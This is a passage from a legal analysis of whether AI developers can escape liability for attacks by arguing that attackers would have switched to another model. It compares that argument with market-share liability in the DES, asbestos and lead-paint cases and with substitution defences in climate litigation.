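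This argument is powerful because courts normally require the plaintiff to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, a filter would have blocked 95% of requests, but 90% of attackers could have switched to B, so the filter would have prevented only 0.95 of the ten harms a year. Each victim would therefore have had only a 9.5% chance of being spared. If no evidence distinguishes one attacker from another, all ten victims lose their cases, even though the developer's carelessness caused nearly one harm a year.

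The result can be just as lopsided in the victims' favor. If only 40% of attackers could have switched, the filter would have prevented 57% of the harms, and all ten victims could recover in full. On these figures, victims could recover only if less than about 47% of attackers could have switched. There is no good estimate of how many real attackers would switch, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove it.

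The ruling on the policeman's vest may not help victims in the usual AI case, where the second model was never used. The appeals court rejected the argument that the faulty vest should be excused because a working one would not have saved the policeman, but the second bullet had actually hit him. A court that limits the exception to causes that operated could accept the developer's argument.

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law is suitable for AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defense of it, though most of the literature favors other rules. Gabriel Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. The diversion argument supports Weil's position, because if the victim doesn't have to identify a missing precaution, the court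 doesn't have to imagine what the attacker would have done if a filter had been in place. The developer could still argue that the attacker could have used another model, but courts reject that argument in pre-emption cases.

The court decided *Anderson* under something close to strict liability. A Minnesota statute made railroads liable for fires set by their engines, whether or not they had been negligent, so Jacob Anderson did not have to prove that his land would have escaped the fire if the locomotive had been better equipped.

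Ramakrishnan would instead adapt negligence law. One proposal would let a case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. That would help a victim who can't find out how the developer built or tested its model. But it relaxes the proof of carelessness, so it doesn't address the diversion argument, which is about causation.

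Courts sometimes relax the proof of causation too. According to Robertson, they do so when applying the usual requirements would be plainly unjust. In the Ford case, nobody had asked Lokey before he died whether he would have heeded a warning about asbestos. The court allowed the jury to infer that he would have, partly because his son-in-law described him as "a by-the-book guy". *Kingston* suggests that a court could go further and require A's developer to prove that the attacker would have switched successfully, just as the railroad had to prove that the other fire was natural.

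A conscientious trooper would probably have heeded a warning. A similar inference from character is less likely to help the victim of an attack, because a determined attacker would probably have tried another model. Evidence about the particular attacker would help more. If B had already refused the same request, or the attacker had tried and failed to run an open-weight model, a jury could reasonably conclude that a filter on A would have stopped the attack.

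## What do courts do when nobody can tell whose product was used?

The rule for merging fires, section 27 of the Restatement, assumes that the court knows which fires were burning. Sometimes a court knows only that one of several suppliers provided the product that did the damage. Suppose attackers shut down a hospital's network with an exploit written by model A, B or C, and investigators recover only the exploit. One model is a cause of the shutdown and the other two are unused substitutes, but the hospital can't prove which is which.

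Under the usual "more likely than not" standard, the plaintiff loses against all three developers, because if the models are equally likely sources, the chance that any one of them was the source is only one in three. Courts and legislatures have found several ways around this problem, mostly in cases about drugs, asbestos and tobacco.

### Two careless hunters

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. A bird flew up between him and them, and both men fired at it from 75 yards away, although they knew where he was standing. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and nobody could tell which man had fired that pellet.

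In *Summers v. Tice* (Carter, 1948), two hunters had fired towards Summers, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. Each hunter was about 50% likely to have fired it, just short of the usual standard of proof, "more likely than not". The Supreme Court of California held both men liable for the whole loss. Carter reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers, and that if one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Lawyers call this alternative liability.

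In the merging-fire cases, both fires burned the property, but in the hunting case, one hunter had to pay for an eye injury he didn't cause. The result was easier to justify because both hunters were in court and each was as likely as not to have caused the injury.

### Two hundred drug companies

From the 1940s until 1971, companies sold the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more, by which time hardly anyone could say whose pills a mother had taken. The companies all used the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. Judith Sindell, who had needed surgery for a malignant bladder tumor, sued eleven of the roughly 200 manufacturers. Five of the eleven were involved in the appeal.

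In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the same court decided that alternative liability didn't fit because perhaps none of the five companies had made the pills. It also refused to treat the companies as having acted together. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but Mosk considered this normal in any industry. He also declined to follow a 1972 case about blasting caps, in which six manufacturers made up nearly the whole U.S. industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. There were too many DES makers for the same reasoning to apply, and the government set many of their standards.

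AI developers that followed one another in dropping safeguards might be hard to treat as joint wrongdoers, because without some agreement between them, a court could call that parallel conduct. The blasting-cap case may be a better precedent, since only a few companies make the most capable models and some of them cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum.

Mosk's own solution, which won by four votes to three, has three steps:

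1. The plaintiff sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken.
2. Each company must then prove that it could not have made the pills. One had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.
3. Each remaining company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market.

The court did not define a substantial share. Mosk returned to the question in 1985, in a case against a company with 10% of national sales, which the court decided was too little.

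The main justification is that, over many cases, each company should pay for about as much harm as it caused. Suppose 100 women each lose $1 million, and a company with 30% of the market made the pills that injured 30 of them. It pays each of the 100 women $300,000, or $30 million in total, which equals the harm its pills did. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay although it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. In this example, there is a 70% chance in each case that another company made the pills that injured the plaintiff.

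Mosk's justification is weaker for a single catastrophe. A developer with a 30% share would pay 30% of the loss whether or not it had caused it, and there would be no other cases to bring its total payments closer to the harm it had caused.

### New York, Wisconsin and Washington

New York's highest court faced nearly 500 DES cases when it decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (Wachtler, 1989). It divided liability by each company's share of the national market, because California had spent years trying to measure smaller markets before giving up. Wachtler admitted that national shares would not match the harm each company had done in New York. He based liability instead on the risk each had created for the public.

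A company therefore could not avoid liability by proving that its pills had not injured the plaintiff. It had to show that it had not sold DES for use in pregnancy at all. Wachtler thought a company would get a windfall if it avoided paying because its pill had a memorable shape or because it sold only to certain pharmacies. Judge Mollen agreed with using national shares, but he would have cleared companies that proved they had not supplied the plaintiff's mother and held the rest jointly and severally liable.

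Wisconsin had adopted a "risk-contribution" rule in 1984. Its court thought market shares were too hard to prove, so it made each company liable in proportion to the risk that company had created for the plaintiff. Market share was only one piece of evidence about that risk, and a company could still prove that its product was not the one used. Wachtler called this the most refined approach, but said it was unworkable when hundreds of juries would each have to assess scores of companies. Washington State started by presuming that all the companies had equal shares. Any company could prove that its share was smaller, which could raise the amount owed by those that couldn't.

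### Asbestos in England and tobacco in Canada

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard claims about men who had breathed asbestos while working for several employers and developed mesothelioma. Medical science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The Lords held that an employer could be liable for carelessly and materially increasing the risk.

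Lord Hoffmann thought DES was a different problem from *Fairchild*. Each employer in *Fairchild* had added to the danger, but a drug bought in one shop is no riskier because another shop sells it too. The AI developers make a similar argument, that a second equal model adds no risk. His reasoning suggests that *Fairchild* would not help the hospital, although he left the question of market shares open.

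In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held each employer liable only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Within three months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma with the Compensation Act 2006, which made the responsible employers jointly and severally liable. *Barker* still applies to other diseases. In a 2016 lung cancer case, six employers who together accounted for 35.2% of a man's asbestos exposure paid 35.2% of the damages.

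*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) shows how far the English rule extends. Enid Costello, an office worker, had breathed a little asbestos at a factory and more from the general atmosphere. The factory raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 in a million to about 28.4 in a million, so there was only about a 15% chance that its asbestos had caused her disease. The Supreme Court held the employer liable, and under the 2006 Act it owed full damages, whereas a DES maker with a 15% market share would have paid only 15% of them.

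British Columbia's Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act (2000) allows the province to sue cigarette companies for the combined cost of treating smokers, without showing who smoked which brand. Each company's liability depends on its market share. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2005, and the other provinces passed similar ones.

None of the provinces' claims reached a judgment. Canada's three main tobacco companies sought protection from their creditors in 2019, after losing an appeal in a separate class action in Quebec. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, about C$24.7 billion of it for the provinces and territories. Much of the money will come from the companies' future profits, so the payments depend partly on how much each company earns.

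### When one supplier is insolvent

Suppose a victim loses $1 million and the possible suppliers are A (50% of the market), B (30%), and C (20%). C is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, and England under *Barker* | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Washington, if A and B both prove their shares | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
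| Washington, if only A can prove its share and nobody can prove C's | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| A's and B's shares increased to cover C's | $625,000 | $375,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, as for mesothelioma in England since 2006 | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | $0 |

In the row for *Barker*, the percentages represent contributions to the risk. The Supreme Court of California settled the state's position in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). It rejected joint and several liability because a company with a tiny market share might have to pay the whole judgment. The plaintiff suggested increasing the solvent companies' shares instead, as in the fourth row. The court thought this less unjust but still refused, because the companies would pay for more harm than their own products had done.

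In California, if C were an open-weight model developer that had no money or was beyond the reach of American courts, the victims would bear C's share of the loss. That share would be large if C had most of the market.

### Why the doctrine stayed small

Most courts have refused to apply market-share liability to anything except DES, usually because the products were not interchangeable. Asbestos products, for example, contain different amounts and types of fiber.

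The handgun case *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) is the closest to AI misuse, because criminals did the harm. Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers had supplied the illegal market through careless marketing. New York's highest court, which had decided *Hymowitz* twelve years earlier, ruled for the manufacturers. It noted that investigators can often identify the make of a gun. More importantly, each company had marketed its guns differently, so its share of sales did not show how much it had contributed to the illegal market. Market share could also be a poor measure of how much each AI developer contributed to misuse if their safeguards differ.

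Courts have disagreed about lead paint. In 1997 Pennsylvania's highest court rejected market-share liability in a case about a house more than a century old. Manufacturers had entered and left the market over that time, and their pigments differed in formula and toxicity.

Wisconsin's highest court reached the opposite result in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005, available on FindLaw). Thomas had suffered lead poisoning as a child and could not tell which company had made the white lead pigment in his homes. The court used a classification by the legal scholar Allen Rostron, in which products can be interchangeable in three senses: they can do the same job, be impossible to tell apart, or pose the same risk. The majority concluded that white lead met all three, because every version colored paint, looked the same on a wall and was dangerous for the same reason.

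The dissenters pointed out that even pigments of the same formula could vary by up to 10% in lead content, and that the paint varied much more. One of the houses had 16 layers of lead paint, and none of the companies had been making white lead when the houses were built in 1900 and 1905. The majority accepted that its rule might make some innocent companies liable, but considered this justified to give victims a remedy.

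The rule helped victims less than the majority may have hoped. Thomas still had to prove that white lead had injured him, and the jury unanimously found for the companies, according to Jones Day (2021), a law firm that defended the manufacturer Sherwin-Williams. About 170 other people sued. Three of them won $2 million each in 2019, but Justia's *Burton v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Co., Inc.* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court threw out the verdicts, partly because the trial judge had let jurors hold companies liable as makers of paint rather than of pigment. Wisconsin's legislature had barred the rule for lead paint in 2011, although Hamilton Consulting, a lobbying firm, notes that the appeals court refused to apply the ban retroactively. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin (2022) recorded that one major defendant had settled with all the plaintiffs.

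Courts have made a few other exceptions. A California court treated brake pads as interchangeable because they contained roughly comparable amounts of a single type of asbestos. A court in New York extended the approach to a gasoline additive that had contaminated groundwater, and Hawaii's highest court used market shares to assign liability for a blood-clotting product that had infected a patient with HIV.

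### Are AI models interchangeable?

Two AI models can be interchangeable in one of Rostron's senses but not in another. They may do the same job, although the tests of Kimi K3 and Beam suggest that this depends on the models and the task. Their outputs may also be hard to tell apart, since an attacker can rewrite an exploit's code.

Uniform risk is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose A and B are equally capable, but A's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and B's stop 20%. A harmful request is then 16 times as likely to get an answer from B as from A. A court that followed the handgun case would probably refuse to treat the two as the same product.

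But the result can depend on what the court counts. In *Thomas*, the majority observed that every milligram of DES posed the same risk, but the risk per pill varied because pills came in different doses. Similarly, A and B pose very different risks per query, but if their answers are equally good, they pose about the same risk per harmful request answered.

The choice of unit also determines each developer's share. Suppose A is a popular hosted model with strong safeguards, B is a smaller hosted model with weak ones, and C is a free open-weight model with none. In one year A receives 2,000 harmful requests and answers 100, B receives 500 and answers 400, and C receives 500 and answers them all. All figures in the table are invented.

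| Measure of the market | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Users | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Queries | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful requests answered | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If an attack costs the hospital $10 million, A's developer owes $8 million by revenue and $1 million by harmful requests answered. C's developer owes nothing by revenue and $5 million by harmful requests. The last measure comes closest to Mosk's aim of matching payments to the harm each product does. (The Shapley value would divide the loss differently again, according to the risk each model adds.)

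Unfortunately, it is also the hardest to measure. A's developer can count only the harmful answers it detects, so worse monitoring would make its share look smaller. C's developer can't see any of the harmful answers its model gives. It could count downloads, but one copy might serve thousands of people while another is never opened, and anyone can pass copies on.

Modified copies make this harder still. Suppose a company downloads C, trains it further for hacking and sells the result. The appeals court in the Wisconsin paint cases faced a somewhat similar question. It ruled, in a passage quoted by Carrier Management (2022), that a company that sold paint containing another firm's pigment could not be liable under the risk-contribution theory. By analogy, C's developer would be responsible for the modified copy and the company that sold it would not. That seems wrong if the modification created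 most of the danger. The majority in *Thomas* had reasoned that mixing white lead into paint did not make the lead more toxic and, if anything, diluted it, whereas training a model for hacking makes it more dangerous.

### The case for using it anyway

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that market-share liability suits AI well because a few very large companies dominate the industry, use similar methods, and learn from one another's products. Some injuries may also take years to appear, as with DES, and Lior gives AI-assisted gene editing as a possible example. She expects the doctrine to encourage companies to keep track of the products they release. Without market-share liability, people who don't know which company's AI harmed them might be unable to sue.

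The last point is the strongest, and it applies directly to the hospital. The others are less convincing for misuse. Similar methods don't guarantee similar safeguards. Lior describes the dominant companies as primarily American, but some of the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, who may be hard to sue in an American court. Without them, a victim might struggle to reach the "substantial share" that *Sindell* requires. DES injuries also took a decade or more to appear, while the hospital would usually discover an attack much sooner. Its evidence is missing because nobody recorded the attackers' session, not because records disappeared over time. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine outside DES.

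The hospital would also have to prove that an AI model was involved. Sindell claimed that her mother had taken DES, whichever company made it, but a skilled person could have written the exploit without any model.

### Logs

Ramakrishnan points out that a company that hosts its model can log how people use it. When attackers use an open-weight model, it is harder to show which model they used. A developer can therefore make itself harder to sue by releasing its model's weights, which is the riskier option. Negligence law partly discourages this, because a court may find that releasing the weights was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would remove this check.

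Much the same applies to a hosted developer deciding whether to keep logs. Suppose there are ten attacks, each costing $10 million. Model A was used in three of them and has an accurately measured market share of 30%. No other developer keeps logs, and all of them were careless. The table shows what A's developer pays in total.

| Rule | If A's developer keeps complete logs | If it keeps none |
|---|---|---|
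| Ordinary proof | $30 million | $0 |
| California's rule | $30 million | $30 million |
| New York's rule | $51 million | $30 million |

Under ordinary proof, logs expose A's developer to three claims that would otherwise fail. Under California's rule, the developer with logs pays $30 million for its own three attacks and nothing for the other seven. Without logs it pays $3 million for each of the ten, which is the same total, so it gains nothing by keeping no records. Under New York's rule, innocence is no defense, so the developer with logs pays $30 million for its own attacks and another $21 million towards the rest. It would pay less if it kept no records. Wachtler could disregard this problem because the DES records were already lost. California's rule is better for AI because companies are still deciding what to record.

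Even so, a developer may struggle to prove that its model did not write something. An attacker can spread the work over several accounts or rewrite the result, and a company may have deleted its logs or promised customers not to keep any. If A and B do clear themselves, the hospital has identified C as the source by elimination. If there are several open-weight models in the market, though, elimination would leave the court with the suppliers whose market shares are hardest to measure.

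### Would another model have done the same?

Market-share liability deals with doubt about who supplied a product, but it doesn't settle whether the harm would have happened without that supplier. That question already arose in the DES cases. If one company had never sold the drug, pharmacists would usually have handed out another company's identical pills, so most of its victims would probably have been injured anyway. Mosk did not treat this as a reason to reduce the companies' liability. He looked at the harm each company's own pills had done, much as courts do in pre-emption cases.

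An AI developer whose only fault was a missing filter can take this point further with the diversion argument, which is that its own filter would have made no difference. If the court accepts this argument from every developer, there is no liability to divide by market share. Greater similarity between the models strengthens both the hospital's case for using market shares and each developer's diversion argument.

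British Columbia's tobacco law divides liability by market share and separately requires the court to presume that smokers would not have been exposed to cigarettes if the company had not broken its duty. A company can reduce its liability by proving otherwise. A legislature that wanted market-share liability to work for AI could add a similar presumption that the attacker would not have succeeded with another model, and leave developers to prove that another model could have replaced theirs.

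## How has the argument that others would supply it anyway fared in climate and other cases?

Governments, oil companies and coal miners have long argued in court that their emissions are too small to matter, or that others would produce the same emissions in their place. The arguments differ because a small contribution still adds to the total harm, while a replaceable one may add nothing. An AI developer with equally capable rivals needs the replacement argument. Courts have mostly rejected the argument that a contribution is too small to matter, while the replacement argument has had mixed results.

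### Small contributions

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts sued. To be heard in federal court, the state had to show that the refusal contributed to an injury, here the loss of coastal land to rising seas, and that winning would probably help. The EPA replied that new American cars contributed too little to matter and that growing emissions from countries such as China and India would probably cancel out any reduction.

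In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both points by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that agencies usually tackle large problems in small steps, so a rule that nobody could sue over a small step would block most challenges to regulation. It added that American transportation produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and that reducing those emissions would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere".

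Chief Justice Roberts pointed out in dissent that the rules would cover only new vehicles, and so only a fraction of the 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions that came from American vehicles. He called it "pure conjecture" that the rules would save any land in Massachusetts. The majority treated states more leniently than private parties, and it was enough for them that winning would reduce the risk "to some extent". The ruling only required the EPA to give a reason based on the statute for its decision, and didn't make anyone pay for lost land.

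Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the courts to make the Netherlands cut its emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government argued that Dutch emissions were tiny by world standards and that the country couldn't solve the problem alone.

The government's best argument concerned the European Union's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions from the industries it covers and lets companies trade permits. The government said that if Dutch companies emitted less, companies in other EU countries could emit more. This "waterbed effect" would make Dutch cuts in those industries as useless as withdrawing model A while B and C remain available. The appeal court replied that other countries had their own duty to cut emissions, and that nobody could assume they would do less than the Netherlands, which lagged behind Germany, the United Kingdom,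 Denmark, Sweden and France. That doesn't fully answer the argument, because under a fixed cap someone else can use the spare permits unless a government cancels them.

In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order to cut emissions for two reasons. First, if a country could excuse itself by pointing to other countries or to its own small share, every country could do the same. Second, the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before it passes a given level of warming, so every cut leaves more room and "no reduction is negligible".

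The first reason applies equally to three AI developers who each argue that the other two would supply the capability anyway. The second applies only to the extent that some attackers can't switch to another developer's model.

### Paying for 0.38% of the damage

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake in the Andes. He sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and increased the risk of a flood. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he asked for 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, because RWE had produced 0.38% of global emissions. That share came to about €17,000, which implies a total cost of around €4.5 million.

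The trial court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, essentially by applying the but-for test. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court found that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, and that all the companies' emissions had mixed so thoroughly that nobody could trace a particular harm to a particular emitter. That reasoning would free every emitter from liability, however large their combined emissions.

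The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and let the case proceed to evidence. Its judges visited Peru in 2022 and heard experts for two days in March 2025. In May 2025 they dismissed the claim because the danger to this house was too low, but said such a claim was possible in principle. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) explains that, in the court's view, a small contribution could be enough if it was not negligible, even if the emissions were lawful. The court did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they don't bind other courts.

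Germany's highest civil court has since been more cautious about a different kind of claim. In May 2026 it decided climate cases brought against BMW and Mercedes-Benz over what companies must do to limit their emissions. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) reports that the court did not accept that it had a role in setting such limits. Lliuya had asked only that RWE pay part of a bill, not that it change its business.

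Dividing costs by each party's contribution avoids the but-for test, but it requires contributions that can be added together. Scientists can estimate a company's share of emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whoever emits it. There is no similar natural unit for measuring the contributions of three AI models that could each have supplied the same attack.

### The International Court of Justice

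In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Carbon Brief's *What the world court’s landmark opinion means for climate change* (2025) reports that the court concluded states can be legally accountable for their emissions and those harmed may be entitled to reparations.

The International Court of Justice accepted that connecting one state's conduct to climate damage is harder than tracing local pollution to its source, but not impossible. A state seeking reparations must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own loss. It can bring a claim against each responsible state separately, and it is no defense that others also pollute. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Unpacking the ICJ's Recent Opinion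 on Climate Change*, the court considered climate science advanced enough to allow findings of causation. The court also said that a state can break its obligations by failing to limit private companies' emissions.

The court treated whether a state breached its duty as a separate question from whether the breach caused damage. Foster (2025), a professor of law at the University of Auckland, describes the duty as one of due diligence, under which states must do their utmost to limit climate change. A state can breach this duty even if no one proves that the breach caused a particular flood or drought. Proof of causation is needed when another state seeks compensation.

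### A replaceable coal mine

Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, near a small town in New South Wales. The mine would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, mostly for making steel. Mining, transporting and burning the coal would have released greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The state's planning authorities refused permission, and the company appealed.

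The company argued that the emissions would occur with or without its mine. Its expert, Dr. Fisher, said that steelmakers had few alternatives to this kind of coal, so if Australia didn't supply it, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Emissions might even rise, because environmental standards there could be lower.

In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales rejected the argument that other mines would supply the coal anyway. He found that the company had not shown that anyone would open a replacement mine. India was taxing coal and expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines too. Substitution also depended on the coal's price and on supply and demand, about which the company had offered no evidence.

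He relied partly on a 2017 American case, *WildEarth Guardians v. US Bureau of Land Management*. The Bureau had approved coal leases on the assumption that customers would otherwise buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. The appeals court called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and found it unsupported and contrary to basic economics. If a large source of coal disappears, the price tends to rise and people burn somewhat less. Even if other mines had replaced 90% of Rocky Hill's coal, refusing permission would still have prevented about 3.8 million tonnes of emissions.

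The experts agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for this kind of coal. Preston used this to show that production would not move to countries with lower standards, and that steelmakers didn't need Rocky Hill. But the same evidence is awkward for his reasoning, because it also suggests that other Australian mines, rather than mines in India, would have replaced much of the coal after all.

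Preston's second answer didn't depend on the evidence. He wrote that a mine's unacceptable effects do not become acceptable because "a hypothetical and uncertain alternative development" might have the same effects. This is closer to a moral argument than a causal one. It is persuasive when the alternative is a mine that may never open, but less so when the substitute already exists. Preston also said that the mine's effects on the landscape and the community were reason enough to refuse it, even without the climate argument.

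An AI developer would probably have better evidence than Gloucester Resources. It could point to a particular open-weight model that anyone can download today, and perhaps to tests showing that this model is about as capable as the developer's own. It would still need evidence that attackers know about the open-weight model and can run it.

### Fuel that Shell resold

The replacement argument did better in *Milieudefensie v. Shell*. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, wanted Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells (scope 3 emissions), by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030, or failing that by 35% or 25%. A district court ordered the 45% cut in 2021. Shell had argued that competitors would take its place, but the court held that Shell was responsible for its own part regardless.

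The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that decision in November 2024 (*Shell plc c Milieudefensie*). It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change, and said that more could be expected of Shell than of most companies. But the 45% cut was a worldwide average, and the court could find no agreed figure for a single company. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning another supplier's coal, Shell's scope 3 emissions would rise while global emissions might fall.

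A careful AI developer could make a similar point. Suppose developer A's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and developer B's stop 20%. If customers who make 100 harmful requests move from B to A, A answers five more harmful requests, but the total answered for those customers falls from 80 to five. A rule that limited each developer's own count of harmful answers would discourage A from winning those customers.

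The court also doubted that an order would work. Shell sells a lot of oil and gas that other companies extract, and it could have met the target by selling less of it. The law firm HFW explains in *Milieudefensie v Shell* that another intermediary would then have supplied the same fuel to the same customers. Milieudefensie had therefore not established that the order would reduce emissions, and without that it had no legal interest in the order. According to another law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, the court also found it too speculative that a ruling against Shell would influence other companies. Preston had been much more willing to believe that others might follow a good example.

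The finding about replacement concerned only fuel that Shell resold. The court thought meeting the world's climate goals would probably require limits on the supply of fossil fuels as well as on demand. It accepted that new oil and gas fields can slow the move to cleaner energy, since investors want to keep using equipment they have already paid for. Shell's plans for new fields might conflict with its duty, but the court didn't have to decide this because Milieudefensie had asked only for a percentage cut.

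The same distinction could apply to AI. If a cloud company stops hosting an open-weight model, its customers can usually find the same model elsewhere, much as Shell's customers could buy oil from another supplier. A developer that trains a more capable model and publishes the weights is more like a company opening a new oil field. Publishing may be even harder to undo than opening a field, because the developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

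Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on May 22, 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell again called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive at the hearing. The court had not ruled by early December. Insurance Journal (2026) expected a decision in early 2027, and Chambers expected one in the second or third quarter. The judges will consider whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and explained its findings properly. They will not hear new evidence, so they will not reconsider whether other traders would have sold the fuel.

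### One victim and thousands of offenders

Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a girl known in court as Amy. Thousands of other people had also obtained images of her. Federal law required offenders to compensate their victims, and Amy asked for about $3.4 million for lost income and treatment costs. Her losses came from knowing that so many people had the images. Her losses would have been practically the same if Paroline had never seen them, and every other offender could make the same argument.

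The trial court awarded no restitution because prosecutors had not shown which losses Paroline had caused, but the appeals court ordered him to pay the full amount, according to Prison Legal News' *Supreme Court Vacates $3.4 Million Child Porn Restitution*.

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a middle course by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that the but-for test is the usual one but thought it would make no sense to compensate someone harmed by one wrongdoer and give nothing to someone harmed by thousands. Each offender should therefore pay an amount that fits his "relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2014), the suggested method is to start with the victim's total losses from the continuing trade in the images, then consider how much the defendant's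 conduct mattered. Relevant facts include how many other offenders there are likely to be, how many images the defendant had, and whether he passed them on.

Kennedy would not make Paroline pay for everything because, as Courthouse News quotes him, Paroline had no contact with most of the other offenders, who might number in the tens of thousands. But the more offenders there are, the less each one pays. If 1,000 people were equally responsible for $3.4 million, each would owe $3,400; with 10,000, each would owe $340. Amy might have to collect from hundreds of people over many years.

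The dissenters disagreed with the majority in opposite directions. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought the law covered only losses a court could trace to the particular defendant. No one could do that here, so in his view Amy should receive nothing until Congress changed the law. He also saw no principled way for a judge to determine one offender's relative role among thousands. Justice Sotomayor read the requirement to pay the "full amount" of a victim's losses literally. She would have held each offender liable for the whole loss, scheduled payments according to what he could afford, and ended collection once the victim had been fully paid.

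Congress responded in 2018 with the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act. It kept the relative-role approach but required each defendant to pay at least $3,000, and it barred victims from recovering more than their total losses. Victims can instead choose a single payment from a government fund, initially $35,000. The minimum spares judges some of the guesswork that worried Roberts, but covering Amy's losses would still take more than 1,100 minimum payments.

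Three months before *Paroline*, the Court had required but-for causation in *Burrage*, a heroin case. One difference is that the finding in *Burrage* would have added years to a prison sentence, while Paroline's guilt was already settled and the dispute was about money. A developer that broke no law would not be in Paroline's position, because a court would first have to find that it had done something wrong.

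There are also far fewer AI developers than offenders in Amy's case. Kennedy's objection to full liability was partly about scale, and it has much less force if only three developers contributed to an attack. His approach also doesn't cover a model the attacker never used, because an unused substitute adds nothing to a hospital's losses, whereas everyone who had Amy's images added something to her distress.

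### Who had to prove what

Nobody knew for certain what competitors or other countries would do, so it mattered a great deal which side had to support its prediction.

| Case | Prediction | Who had to provide support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildEarth* | Customers would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere | The agency that approved the leases | The court rejected the agency's analysis |
| Rocky Hill | Investors would open mines abroad | The mining company | The court refused permission |
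| *Urgenda* | Companies would move production abroad | The government | The courts ordered the cut |
| Shell, on appeal | An order would reduce emissions even though others could sell the fuel | The environmental group | The court dismissed the claim |

In all four cases, the side that had to provide the evidence lost. The cases were of different kinds and fell under different laws, so they don't prove a rule. But in AI cases too, whichever side has the burden of proof will probably lose if it lacks a good estimate of how many attackers would switch models. A developer is better placed to make that estimate because it can study its own logs and test its rivals' models.

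The argument's success also depends on the remedy sought. In *Urgenda*, the appeal court said that causation plays only a limited role when someone seeks an order instead of damages, because a real danger is enough. That seems to favor claims for a change of conduct, but the Shell case shows that a court may refuse an order that would have no effect. In a claim for damages, B's mere availability is no defense if the attacker used A, though the diversion argument may be. A campaigner asking a court to make A's developer add a filter would have to address from the start the possibility that attackers would move to B.

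A duty that applies regardless of what others do helps the claimant but may not be enough. The Dutch courts found such a duty in both cases. In *Urgenda*, they could also point to an international consensus that developed countries should cut emissions by 25% to 40%, but Milieudefensie had no comparable figure for Shell. This may be less of a problem for AI, because each developer can fulfil a duty to test its model and filter dangerous requests without anyone having to divide a worldwide total.

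### Where AI differs from emissions

The rulings on small contributions fit AI accidents well, because injuries from separate chatbots add up much as emissions from separate power stations do. They fit misuse less well, because the second and third models in the three-model example add nothing, whereas the third of three equal power stations adds as much carbon dioxide as the first.

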